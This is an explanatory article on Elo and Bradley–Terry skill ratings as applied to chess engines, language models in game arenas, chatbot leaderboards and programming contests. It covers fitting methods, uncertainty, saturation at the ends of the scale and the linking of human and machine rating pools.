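# Elo and other skill ratings as measures of AI capability, and why they flatten at the top and bottom of the scale

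## What a skill rating is

A skill rating is a number that represents how strong a player is at a game or other contest. A rating system fits one number per player to the results of past games, so that the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed the best-known system for the United States Chess Federation around 1960. Chess federations and gaming sites use it or a close variant. AI researchers use it to rate programs that play board games and chatbots whose answers people compare in pairs. They also use almost the same mathematics to rate models that answer test questions.

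Chess needs such a system because a game's result depends on both players, whereas a sprinter's time is meaningful without knowing who else ran. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, pointed out that chess offers no absolute way to evaluate a performance, because a single game yields only a 1, a half or a 0, and even a tournament score reflects only how the player did against those particular opponents. Someone who takes eight points out of ten from beginners may well be weaker than someone who takes three out of ten from grandmasters. To compare the two, one has to infer every player's strength from the results at once, since the opponents' strengths are also unknown.

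### From ratings to expected scores

The link between ratings and results is the expected score: the average result a player should get in a game, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. In the Elo system it depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

`E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))`

| Lead in Elo points | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds |
|---|---|---|
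| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

The odds in the last column are the expected score divided by one minus the expected score. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* expresses the same relation in terms of winning, so that a player with a 400-point lead should be ten times more likely to win. This is exact only when draws are impossible. An expected score of 0.75 could mean winning three of every four games, or winning half and drawing the other half, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

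The expected scores in the middle column bunch together as they approach 100%. The first 200 points of lead add 26 percentage points to the expected score, while the step from 400 to 800 adds only 8. Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, don't bunch up this way. Rearranging the formula shows that a rating lead is 400 times the base-10 log-odds, so another 400 points always multiplies the odds by ten, whatever the starting lead.

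The figure of 400 comes from chess custom. Elo inherited a scale with classes 200 points wide. He first assumed that a player's performances follow a bell-shaped normal distribution around an average, with a standard deviation of one class. Under that assumption, the odds across one class are 3.17 to 1, which is very close to the square root of ten. Using exactly the square root of ten makes the odds ten to one across two classes, or 400 points, and gives the formula above, which is a logistic curve. For small gaps the two curves are practically the same. At 600 points the normal curve gives 0.983 and the logistic curve 0.969, which are odds of 58 to 1 and 31 to 1. Elo suspected that the logistic curve described large gaps better, but no one had properly tested this when he wrote.

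Another advantage of log-odds is that they add. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, then A leads C by 400, and the system predicts an expected score of 0.91 for A against C even if they have never met. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this property to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and show what follows from it. If the log-odds of one player over another are a function of their two strengths, and the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C equal those of A over C, then a player's log-odds against an equal must be zero, and swapping the players must flip the sign. The log-odds must therefore equal a quantity for the first player, called the rating, minus the same quantity for the second. This gives the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of two players' strengths. The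 Elo formula is the same model with the ratio written as a difference of logarithms.

Results that behave this way are additive, but real results need not be. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can represent all three results. Even in chess, where the approach works well, ratings need to be checked against real games. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) compressed its whole rating list on 1 March 2024 because real games had stopped matching the expected scores in its handbook, according to its *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025).

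### Anchors and pools

Adding 1,000 points to every rating in a list changes none of the predictions, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. As Elo put it, "It is only differences on the scale that have real significance". Chess has no natural reference points like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer, so someone has to choose an anchor, a player or an average whose rating stays fixed. Elo set 2000 as the upper limit for a strong club player because American chess players were already used to it, and he remarked that other numbers would have worked.

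Ratings from Game Arena, a platform on which Google DeepMind and Kaggle have language models play games against each other, show how much the choice of anchor affects the numbers. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets the lowest-rated model on its chess list to 0. Adding a weaker model would therefore raise every other rating on the list, even though no model had improved. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which rates 39 models across ten games, avoids this problem by fixing the average rating of a group of models that have not changed. OpenAI's model o3 is rated 1009 on the chess list and 164.5 on the ten-game list. Neither figure means much by itself, and the 1009 is not comparable to a human club player's rating of 1009.

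The gaps between models also differ between the two lists. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview leads o3 by 288 points in chess, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.84, but by 13 points over the ten games, which corresponds to an expected score close to 0.5. Some of this difference arises because the lists cover different games. The lists also come from different pools. A pool is the set of players whose results against one another determine a set of ratings. Plomecka and colleagues therefore describe their ratings as "conditional on the model pool".

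Ratings are comparable across a pool only if game results connect its players. If two groups have never played each other, any rating gap between them fits the results equally well. According to Hamilton and colleagues, ratings are finite if and only if, however the pool is split in two, someone on each side has beaten someone on the other. An undefeated player fails this condition and has no finite rating, because a higher rating always fits a perfect score slightly better.

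### Where the method came from

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the model in the late 1920s (citations give both 1928 and 1929) to rank chess players in a tournament where some pairs had met more often than others. According to the statistician Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo gave each player an unknown strength, set the chance that one player beats another to the first player's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. He also saw that the strengths needed an anchor, so he made them add up to 100 in his worked example, the New York tournament of 1924. Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician who had won that tournament, wrote to him in appreciation, but hardly anyone else noticed the work.

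Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952 without knowing of Zermelo's work, and it is now usually named after them. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, a short note on the history, faults Zermelo for not explaining that the logarithm of strength puts players on a linear scale, whereas Bradley and Terry told their readers to base any comparison of differences on the logarithms. The note also observes that Georg Rasch's model of examinations has the same form, with a test question as the opponent. At the end of the decade, the United States Chess Federation asked a committee under Elo to overhaul its ratings. Elo, who does not appear to have known Zermelo's paper either, produced a system simple enough for clerks to update by hand for thousands of players whose strength kept changing. The federation used it from 1960 and FIDE from 1970.

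The first program to receive a chess rating was Mac Hack VI, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which was rated 1239 in February 1967. Language models received ratings much later, based on people's preferences instead of game results. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted Elo scores to the choices of paid workers who compared models' responses. In May 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public website where visitors chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its first list used 4,700 votes to rank nine models, with ratings from 1169 down to 858. By December the site had more than 130,000 votes, and its operators replaced Elo's running updates with a Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes at once (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023), because most models, unlike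 chess players, stay the same from one month to the next.

### Why a rating can go flat

Every game has a ceiling and a floor, levels of ability beyond which further differences in ability no longer change results. A careful child can reach the ceiling in noughts and crosses, and will then draw every game against a careful grandmaster. At the floor, two players who pick their moves at random will score the same against each other on average, even if one knows much more about openings. Saturation is the flattening of a rating or score at either end.

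"Saturation" is also used more loosely. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), an analysis of 60 standard AI tests, found no agreed working definition. The term can mean that models have come near human performance, that scores have hit a fixed maximum, or that statistics can no longer separate the leading models. The paper calls a test saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top performers. That is a sensible way to detect saturation, but it doesn't identify the cause. A flat rating has at least three possible causes, which call for quite different responses.

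Ratings can flatten at the top because players can't improve on perfect play. In checkers, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007, with a long computer search, that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Once two programs both play perfectly, each has an expected score of 0.5 against the other, so their log-odds are zero and no further ability on either side can create a rating gap. Four in a Row, also among the games that Plomecka and colleagues use, is a forced win for whoever moves first, so perfect players who take turns going first split the points. A game is solved in this sense when its result under perfect play is known, but models can still be a long way from playing it perfectly. Nobody has solved chess, so its rating ceiling can only be estimated.

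In other cases the players do differ, but the data cannot show it. A 10-point lead means an expected score of about 0.514. In a game without draws, two such players would have to meet nearly 5,000 times before the lead was two standard errors above zero, while a 100-point lead would need only about 50 games. In one of several examples on the ten-game list, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash are both rated 201.4, after 5,323 and 9,037 games, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 193 to 210 and 195 to 207. The newer model could be several points better or several points worse. The list cannot measure a step that small, so the equal ratings do not show that progress has stopped. The organisers' scheduling software already gives more games to closely rated pairs. Those within 40 points of each other used 96 per cent of their allotted games, and those at least 500 points apart used 16 per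 cent.

A player can also run out of suitable opponents. If one new chess model is 800 points above its nearest rival and another is 1,200 points above that same rival, they should drop one point in a hundred games and one in a thousand respectively. Over the 40 games per pair that Game Arena plays in chess, both would most likely finish with a perfect score, and the results would show almost nothing of the 400-point gap between them. The same problem affects models that lose every game. Enough extra games would in principle tell such players apart, but far fewer are needed against an opponent of roughly their own strength. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they tried to place their models on an outside scale by matching them against Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable skill levels. They warn that the placement is less reliable for models outside the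 range of the engine levels they used.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also argue that head-to-head games, unlike fixed tests, resist saturation because the opponents improve along with the models. This is a convincing answer to a shortage of opponents, since each strong new model is an opponent that could beat the next one. It helps less with closely matched pairs, which need more games to separate however strong they are. It does not help at all in a game like checkers once the leaders play perfectly, because a new perfect player will only draw with them.

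## How ratings are fitted to results

A rating system can adjust two players' ratings after each game, as Elo does, or keep all the results and fit every rating at once with the Bradley–Terry model. Both are ways to find the ratings that make the observed results most probable. Updating after each game gradually reduces the influence of old results, while fitting all the results at once gives every game the same weight, regardless of age.

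### Updating after each game

After each game, the Elo system replaces a player's rating R with

`R + K × (score − expected score)`

The expected score is calculated from the two players' ratings before the game, and K is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. The further the result is from the expected score, the more the ratings change. Suppose K is 32, a common choice, and a player rated 1500 meets one rated 1700. The weaker player's expected score is 0.24, so a win adds 24.3 points, a draw adds 8.3 and a loss subtracts 7.7. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

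Elo did not derive this rule from a statistical principle, but it turns out to follow from one. The log-likelihood of a result is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. If p is the expected score of A against B, and S is 1 when A wins and 0 when A loses, it equals

`L = S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)`

Ratings that make L larger explain the game better, so the useful quantity is the slope of L as A's rating changes. Let s stand for 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, which converts natural-log units into Elo points. On the logistic curve, p rises by p(1 − p)/s for each point added to A's rating, which gives

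`dL/dR = [S/p − (1 − S)/(1 − p)] × p(1 − p)/s = (S − p)/s`

In the gradient of the log-likelihood, the p(1 − p) cancels, leaving the score minus the expected score, divided by a constant. Elo's update is therefore a step of stochastic gradient ascent on the log-likelihood of the latest game, and K sets the length of the step. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that the cancellation works only for the logistic curve. With the normal curve that Elo first used, the same update is only approximately a gradient step, though Szczecinski thinks the difference hardly matters in practice.

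A larger K corrects ratings faster but makes them noisier. By Szczecinski's formulas, about 63 per cent of the remaining error in a player's starting rating disappears every 4s/K games, which is 35 games when K is 20 and 12 games when K is 60. But the ratings never settle completely, because each new result moves them up or down. Their long-run variance is about sK/2, so their standard deviation is 42 points when K is 20 and 72 points when K is 60. A small K can leave ratings far from where they should be for years. Szczecinski analysed six years of the Elo system that FIFA, football's governing body, uses for its men's ranking, and found that most national teams' ratings had not converged.

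Noise also makes predictions overconfident. Part of any measured lead is luck, so the player in front tends to do slightly worse than the formula predicts. In Szczecinski's simulation of 30 players, dividing rating gaps by about 1.13 gave the best predictions when K averaged 20, but the best divisor rose to about 1.45 when K was 60. With K at 60, a measured lead of 200 points was therefore worth about 138.

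### Fitting all the results at once

The Bradley–Terry fit adds up the log-likelihoods of all the games on record and finds the ratings that make the total as large as possible:

`L = Σ [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]`

The total peaks where the slope worked out above is zero for every player, which happens when each player's actual points equal the points that the ratings predict against that player's opponents. If wins connect the pool in the way described earlier, there is only one peak, and any method that keeps climbing will reach the same ratings, apart from the choice of anchor.

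Plomecka and colleagues start by giving every model the same strength. They then repeatedly replace each model's strength with

`points scored / Σ [1 / (own strength + opponent's strength)]`

where the sum runs over that model's games, until the numbers stop changing. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of each strength by 400 gives ratings in Elo points.

If everyone plays everyone else equally often, the fit ranks players by total points, so a big win counts for more than a narrow one. *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), a study of programs trained to play the card game Exploding Kittens, compares a player that wins two matches 70–30 and loses two 45–55 with a player that wins three matches 52–48 and loses one 48–52. The first beats fewer opponents but gets the higher rating, because it wins 57.5 per cent of its games and the second wins 51 per cent. In a tournament of 50 of Kumar's programs,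 the one that won the most games came eighth by number of opponents beaten.

The two methods can give very different ratings for the same record. Suppose two models start level, K is 32, and one wins their first ten games and loses the next ten. The running update leaves that model 130 points behind, with an expected score of 0.32, while the Bradley–Terry fit rates the two equally. The running update may well give the better estimate for a chess player whose form has collapsed. But when two programs have not changed, the order of their results is due to chance, and a method that depends on it discards information.

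Plomecka and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry fit for language models because each released version has fixed weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. LMSYS reported much more stable ratings after Chatbot Arena made the same choice. This reasoning fails if something else about the player changes. When Plomecka and colleagues updated the software that presents each position to a model and reads its move, they entered the affected models as new players and had eight of them play again.

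Elo's update is still a good method for a large pool of players that changes constantly. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that, when results follow the Bradley–Terry model, the update learns the players' strengths at a rate competitive with the best known methods. The update also needs no record of past games.

Later systems for human players extend Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is. Glicko, which Mark Glickman introduced in 1995, stores a "rating deviation" with each rating. A player rated 1500 with a deviation of 50 probably has a true strength between 1402 and 1598. When a player's deviation is large, each game changes their own rating more and their opponent's rating less. The deviation grows while a player is inactive. Glicko-2 adds a measure of how erratic a player's results are. Microsoft's TrueSkill also stores an uncertainty, but it uses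 a normal curve and can rate individuals from team games. The gains in accuracy over plain Elo are small. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) compared Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill on eight sets of results, including online chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena votes, and found that all three predicted about equally well.

### Ties

Most systems count a draw as half a win and half a loss, so S in the formulas above is ½. This rule is exact under a model in which each game consists of two half-games and a player wins each of them independently with probability p. Winning both is a win, winning one is a draw and winning neither is a loss. The log-likelihood of such a game is twice the usual formula with S equal to 1, ½ or 0, plus a constant, so the same ratings maximise it. Under this model, equal players draw half their games and players 400 points apart draw about 17 per cent.

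How often draws occur depends on the game. Some statistical models include an extra parameter for this, but Plomecka and colleagues leave it out, as many leaderboards do. Omitting it is reasonable for predicting average scores but can distort estimates of uncertainty. If equal players draw four games out of five, the variance of their scores is 0.05 per game, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. A formula that treats each game as a coin flip will overstate the standard error of the rating gap by a factor of more than two.

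### When no set of ratings fits

Suppose A scores 75% against B, B scores 75% against C, and A scores 90% against C. The odds are 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. Since 3 times 3 is 9, the results are additive, and ratings spaced 191 points apart reproduce all three exactly.

Now suppose that A scores only 80% against C and nothing else changes. The two 75% results imply that A is 382 points ahead of C, while their own games imply 241. No set of ratings can satisfy both, so the fit has to compromise. If each pair plays equally often, B must lie midway between the others. Let d be the size of each step and E(d) the expected score at a lead of d points. A's expected points have to match A's actual points:

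`E(d) + E(2d) = 0.75 + 0.80 = 1.55`

The solution is a step of about 149 points, which makes the expected scores 0.70 and 0.85.

| | A against B | B against C | A against C | Size of each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive results | 75% | 75% | 90% | 191 points |
| Non-additive results | 75% | 75% | 80% | 149 points |
| Scores predicted by the 149-point fit | 70% | 70% | 85% | |

A still dominates B as much as before, and B still dominates C as much, but the distance from A to C has shrunk from 382 points to 298. More games would not restore it, because the misfit between the rating model and the results is enough to compress the scale. This happens whenever weak players do better against much stronger ones than additive ratings imply. When they do worse, the scale stretches. If A scored 96% against C, for example, the distance between them would grow to 444 points.

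When the results don't fit the model, the ratings also depend on how often each pair plays. In the 80% case, the steps approach 191 points if A and C hardly ever meet, and 120 points if nearly all the games are between A and C. In the additive case, they are 191 points under any schedule. Two leaderboards with the same players and the same win rate for each pair could therefore show different rating gaps because the pairs played different numbers of games.

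Real results usually depart from the Bradley–Terry model in some way. Tang and colleagues split each of their eight datasets in two, fitted ratings to one half, and checked whether adding those ratings to the model improved its fit to the other half. If the model were true, the added ratings would contribute only noise. They improved the fit in seven of the datasets, and a variant of the test rejected the model for Chatbot Arena as well.

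Elo's predictions nevertheless held up well. Tang and colleagues compared them with those of more flexible methods, which give each player several numbers or use each pair's own record, and can therefore represent cycles. They measured average log loss, which is lower for better predictions and equals 0.693 for guessing 50% every time. In StarCraft, with about 39 games per player, Elo scored 0.571 and the pairwise records 0.675. In Hearthstone, with only 27 competitors and more than 4,600 games each, both flexible methods did slightly better than Elo. Tang and colleagues suggest that flexible methods need more games because they have more to learn. Gradient updates also mathematically guarantee that, over enough games, Elo's average loss comes close to that of the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight, even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. This is reassuring about predictions for the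 matchups that occur, but it does not make the size of a rating gap any more meaningful, and the 149-point step above is itself the best available fit.

### Confidence intervals

A different set of games between the same players would have produced somewhat different ratings, and the usual way to estimate how different is the bootstrap. It samples a new set of games at random from the real ones, with replacement, so some games appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the ratings, and repeats both steps hundreds of times. The middle 95 per cent of a player's refitted ratings form the player's confidence interval. Plomecka and colleagues use 500 repetitions and sample separately for each pair and each order of play, so every repetition keeps the original number of games in each matchup. Because they resample actual results, the intervals reflect the real draw rate.

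Refitting hundreds of times is slow when there are many results. LMArena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, computes its intervals from a formula instead, according to its *Arena-Rank*. In an example fit to votes released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124, with an interval from 1118 to 1131.

These intervals cover only sampling error. In the three-player example, a million games per pair would give a very narrow interval around 149 points, even though that step matches none of the actual results. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, found a similar problem in ratings based on the verdicts of AI judges instead of human voters. Their eight judges mostly put 55 chatbots in the right order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 against the human ratings. But the ratings were off by 27 to 63 points on average, because the judges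 made strong models look too strong and weak ones too weak. The bootstrap cannot detect this bias, since every resample contains it.

Confidence intervals also don't protect against deliberate interference. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the votes with the most influence on a Bradley–Terry fit. Reversing just 3 of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model came first. The top place can change this easily when the leaders' ratings are almost equal. But across the paper's seven datasets, reversing two neighbours so decisively that their intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes on average.

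### Players who always win or always lose

A player that has won every game has no finite Bradley–Terry rating. Bootstrapping the results doesn't produce one, because the player also wins every game in each resample.

The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about how strong players are likely to be before they have played. The fit then maximises the log-likelihood plus the logarithm of the prior, and extreme ratings carry a penalty. Plomecka and colleagues use a standard normal prior in the software that decides which models should play next. In natural-log units it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, or 174 Elo points. For a player with n straight wins over an opponent whose rating stays at 0, the best rating θ, in natural-log units, satisfies

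`n × (1 − p) = θ`

The left side is the upward push from the wins, which weakens as p approaches 1, and the right side is the pull of the prior towards zero. The two sides are equal at a θ of 2.13, or 370 Elo points, with 20 wins, and at 584 points with 100 wins.

The player may be no stronger in the second case than in the first, and neither number is really a measurement. Other published fitting methods would turn the same records into very different ratings. Kargi and Salinas use a much weaker penalty, equivalent to a normal prior with a standard deviation of about 1,230 points. For their published ratings, Plomecka and colleagues use no normal prior. They add one hundred-millionth of a win for each side to every pairing, which is just enough to keep the arithmetic from breaking down. Applied to a pool of two players, the three choices give:

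| Straight wins | Standard normal prior | Penalty used by Kargi and Salinas | Tiny added wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 370 | 911 | 3,720 |
| 100 | 584 | 1,151 | 4,000 |

The standard normal prior implies that a player with a 20–0 record would score about 89% in future games. With the tiny added wins instead, the same record implies one loss in about two billion games. For a player with a 0–20 record, the two methods imply a score of about 11% and one win in about two billion games.

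Elo's running update never produces an infinite rating, because each game changes the rating by at most K points. If a player starts at 0, with K at 32 and the opponent's rating again held at 0, 20 straight wins raise the player's rating to about 218. The starting rating and K act as a prior, and the result depends just as much on them.

### How much information a game carries

A lopsided game carries little information even when the record isn't perfect. Statisticians measure the information in a game by how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak, since a sharp peak leaves little doubt about where the best rating lies. In natural-log units the slope is S − p. The result S does not depend on the ratings, and p changes at the rate p(1 − p), so the curvature, with its sign reversed, is

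`information per game = p(1 − p)`

If there are no draws and one player has probability p of winning each game, the standard error of the rating gap after n games is about 174 / √(n × p(1 − p)) points. The product p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the players are equal. The table shows how many games are needed for a standard error of 20 points.

| True gap in Elo points | Expected score of the stronger player | Information per game | Games needed | Compared with equal players |
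|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 302 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.183 | 413 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 913 | 3 |
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.030 | 2,539 | 8 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.0098 | 7,696 | 25 |

At a gap of 800 points, the whole estimate rests on rare upsets, and 100 games might easily contain none of them or three.

A model's total information is the sum of p(1 − p) over its games, so a model with few opponents near its level has an uncertain rating. In the chess ratings from Plomecka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 is in the middle of the list and has an interval 80 points wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the bottom, has only three other models within 400 points, and its interval is 189 points wide.

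Measuring a large gap takes fewer games if both players also face an intermediate player. Measuring an 800-point gap directly, with a standard error of 20 points, takes about 7,700 games. With a third player halfway between the two, the same precision takes about 1,830 games for each half of the gap, or about 3,650 in total. This method depends on the results being additive. If they are not, as when A scored only 80% against C, the two halves will add up to a precise figure that differs from the gap measured in direct games.

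## How humans and AI systems are placed on one scale

Humans and AI systems mostly play against their own kind, so they form separate pools. The pools share a scale only through players who have faced opponents from both. If the games that link the pools misstate the gap between them by 100 points, every rating in one pool will be off by 100 points relative to the other, and more games within either pool won't correct the error.

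Often only a few games link the two pools. With twelve games between equal players, the offset between the pools has a standard error of about 100 points by the formula given earlier, or somewhat less if many games are drawn. Games at a single rating level also can't show whether a point is worth the same in both pools. Suppose a 100-point gap on an engine list corresponds to only 70 points when the same engines play humans. If the pools were linked at 2800, ratings would be correct at that level, but an engine listed at 3800 would be 300 points too high on the human scale.

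### Chess engines and human players

The Swedish Computer Chess Association (SSDF) rates engines by playing them against each other, and in its early years it tried to keep its list in line with human ratings. The Chessprogramming wiki records seven corrections between 1985 and 2000, all downward and totalling about 280 points. The last lowered every program's rating by 100 points, though no program had become weaker, because the top of the list looked too high compared with human players. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses SSDF ratings, so the lead over human champions that it shows for computers depends partly on corrections like these.

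Few games with humans were available to guide the corrections. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan counts only a few hundred at most, in the low hundreds, for all notable human–computer games played under standard tournament conditions over 40 years, with a dozen at most for any major version of a program. His table of major events includes Vladimir Kramnik's 4–2 loss to Deep Fritz in 2006. The last human opponents in the table lost to Pocket Fritz, a phone program, in 2009. Engines have improved a great deal since then, almost entirely by beating other engines.

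The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), run by a group of engine testers, give the best engines ratings of about 3,800 in ordinary chess. On its blitz list of 16 May 2026, CCRL (2026) ranked Stockfish 17.1 first at 3792, plus or minus 10 points. The list is based on 1.96 million games among 2,782 programs. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives higher ratings for two chess variants, Fischer Random and Chess324, which shuffle the pieces' starting squares.

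| List | Date | First-placed engine | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL blitz | May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 |
| CCRL Chess324 | September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3829 |
| CCRL Fischer Random | September 2026 | Reckless 0.9.0 | 4101 |

Stockfish 18 is also second on the Fischer Random list, at 4093, which is 264 points above its Chess324 rating. The two lists use different games, opponents and anchors. Computer Chess Index (2026), a separate rating project, rates Stockfish 18 at 3553, 3627 or 3665, depending on how much time the engines have to calculate.

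The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in May 2014. Stockfish's 3792 is 910 points higher, and on a shared scale Carlsen would score about one point in 190 games. But engine lists probably exaggerate such gaps. A long-running forum discussion among engine developers and testers produced two ways to convert the numbers. nimh, in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, fitted a curve based on how accurately humans and engines play. Laskos, in the same thread, preferred a straight line:

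`FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840`

The two scales meet at 2800 under this rule, and above that each CCRL point is worth 0.7 of a FIDE point. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engines Rybka and Komodo, supported the rule with results from his own handicap matches against grandmasters. Komodo was about 300 points stronger than the older Rybka versions on engine lists, but did only about 200 points better against humans. Kaufman attributed the difference to engine testers starting games from randomised openings, whereas a human who expects to lose can steer towards a drawish one.

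He also had little data. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin, then rated near 2600, played eight games against Rybka, drawing two and losing six. A score of 7–1 implies a lead of 338 points, which puts Rybka at about 2940, or nearly 3000 after allowing for Benjamin having White in every game. If Rybka had won one of the two drawn games, the estimate would have been 132 points higher. Kaufman had also prepared Rybka's openings to avoid easy draws, and thought that Benjamin might have drawn several games against a normal selection of openings.

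The conversions become much less reliable away from the levels where humans and engines have played each other. Another forum member found two tables by nimh that convert the same CCRL rating of 1500 to FIDE ratings of 2080 and 624. Laskos suspected that the factor for the best engines had already fallen to between 0.40 and 0.50. The next table applies different assumptions to Stockfish's blitz rating. The results are only rough, because Laskos made his rule in 2016 for slower games.

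| Assumption | Stockfish on the FIDE scale | Lead over 2882 | Carlsen's expected points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL points equal FIDE points | 3792 | 910 | 0.5 |
| Laskos's factor of 0.70 | 3494 | 612 | 2.9 |
| A factor of 0.50 all the way from 2800 | 3296 | 414 | 8.4 |

Stockfish is far stronger than any human under all three assumptions, but its lead is more than twice as large in the first row as in the last.

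### Engines as go-betweens

One substitute for matches against top players is to give an engine a rating in both pools and use it as a link. Computer Chess Index (2026) runs bots on Lichess, a free chess site with a large human membership, and rates the same bots in controlled matches against engines. Its Stockfish 18 bot has a rating of 3582 among engines and 2981 in Lichess blitz. Across all its bots, the project found a rough relationship:

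`Lichess rating = engine rating / 1.8225 + 987`

This formula converts a 100-point gap among engines to a gap of only 55 points on Lichess. Its prediction is within 30 points for the Stockfish bot, but far too high for a bot that picks its moves at random. The random bot is rated 0 among engines, so the formula predicts a Lichess rating of 987, but the bot's actual blitz rating there is 446. The project has not yet adopted the formula for calibration.

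Lichess bots also play one another, so their "human" ratings are based partly on games with no human players. Human players vary greatly in how well they play against bots. Chessiverse, a company that calibrates its chess bots through four anchor bots on Lichess, reports that two people rated 2000 on Lichess can perform very differently against its bots.

Chris Tatham, a programmer in the forum discussion that Laskos took part in, gave figures for his own weak engine that show how much its rating depends on the method used to link engine and human scales. The engine was rated 1441 on a CCRL list, but 2000 to 2100 on the Free Internet Chess Server after several thousand games against humans. Tatham, whose last official rating was 1456, scored 28% against the engine, which would place it at about 1620, or lower if his own play had declined since that rating, as he believed. These figures span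 some 600 points. In *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, lkaufman found an even larger difference for an engine with a CCRL blitz rating of 1009, whose download page gave a Lichess blitz rating of 2050.

Game Arena estimates human ratings for language models from their matches against Stockfish levels that have themselves been assigned human ratings. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the organisers published an "estimated human rating" of 1686 for OpenAI's o3 and 1395 for xAI's Grok 4. Any error in the ratings assigned to the Stockfish levels carries over to the models' ratings.

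### Ratings from programming contests

In competitive programming, humans and AI systems can attempt the same problems without playing each other. Codeforces, a site that holds timed contests, gives each human contestant an Elo-like rating based on their rank in each contest. After a contest, it gives each problem a difficulty rating d, chosen so that a contestant rated d had a 50% chance of solving it.

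*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a coding benchmark, uses these difficulties to rate AI models. It treats each problem as an opponent whose rating is its difficulty, so the Elo formula gives the model's chance of solving it. A model that solves half of a set of problems rated 2000 gets a rating near 2000, and one that solves 76% gets about 2200. The benchmark fits the rating to all the model's successes and failures at once, with a normal prior. The rating puts the model on the same scale as human contestants and accounts for how hard the problems were, unlike a plain percentage of problems solved.

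In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI researchers estimated a model's rating from its contest ranks. They calculated the total score the model would have had in each test contest and where that score would have placed it among the human entrants. They then found the rating that made those placings most likely, given the humans' ratings. As a check, they applied the method to human contestants and recovered their known ratings. By this measure, o3 would have been among the top 200 active contestants in the world, although the best humans were still much stronger.

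The two methods can disagree because Codeforces awards fewer points for slower solutions. A Codeforces member made this argument in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, about the rating of 2727 that OpenAI had announced for o3. Humans usually solve problems at their own level late in a contest, when the points have dropped, but a language model that can solve a problem at all may do so almost immediately. The model's speed could therefore earn it the same rank as a 2727-rated human who can solve harder problems.

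In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached a Codeforces rating of 3455 without tools (quoted by Codeforces user dhuamanilu, 2026). That rating is well within the range for Legendary Grandmaster, one of the site's highest titles. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the company calculated the rating itself from a single attempt at each of 222 problems, which were set between April and October 2025 and rated above 1500 by another site, clist.by. OpenAI's earlier simulations allowed ten submissions. Deep Think's 728-point lead over o3 surely reflects a large improvement, but the exact size of that improvement is uncertain because the problems and rules differed.

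Neither method can measure a model that solves every problem and finishes first in every contest. Like an undefeated chess player, it has no finite rating without a prior. Suppose a model solves twelve out of twelve problems, all rated 3000. If successes on different problems are independent, a model with a rating of 3219 would do this 5% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the rating is above about 3200, but it sets no upper limit.

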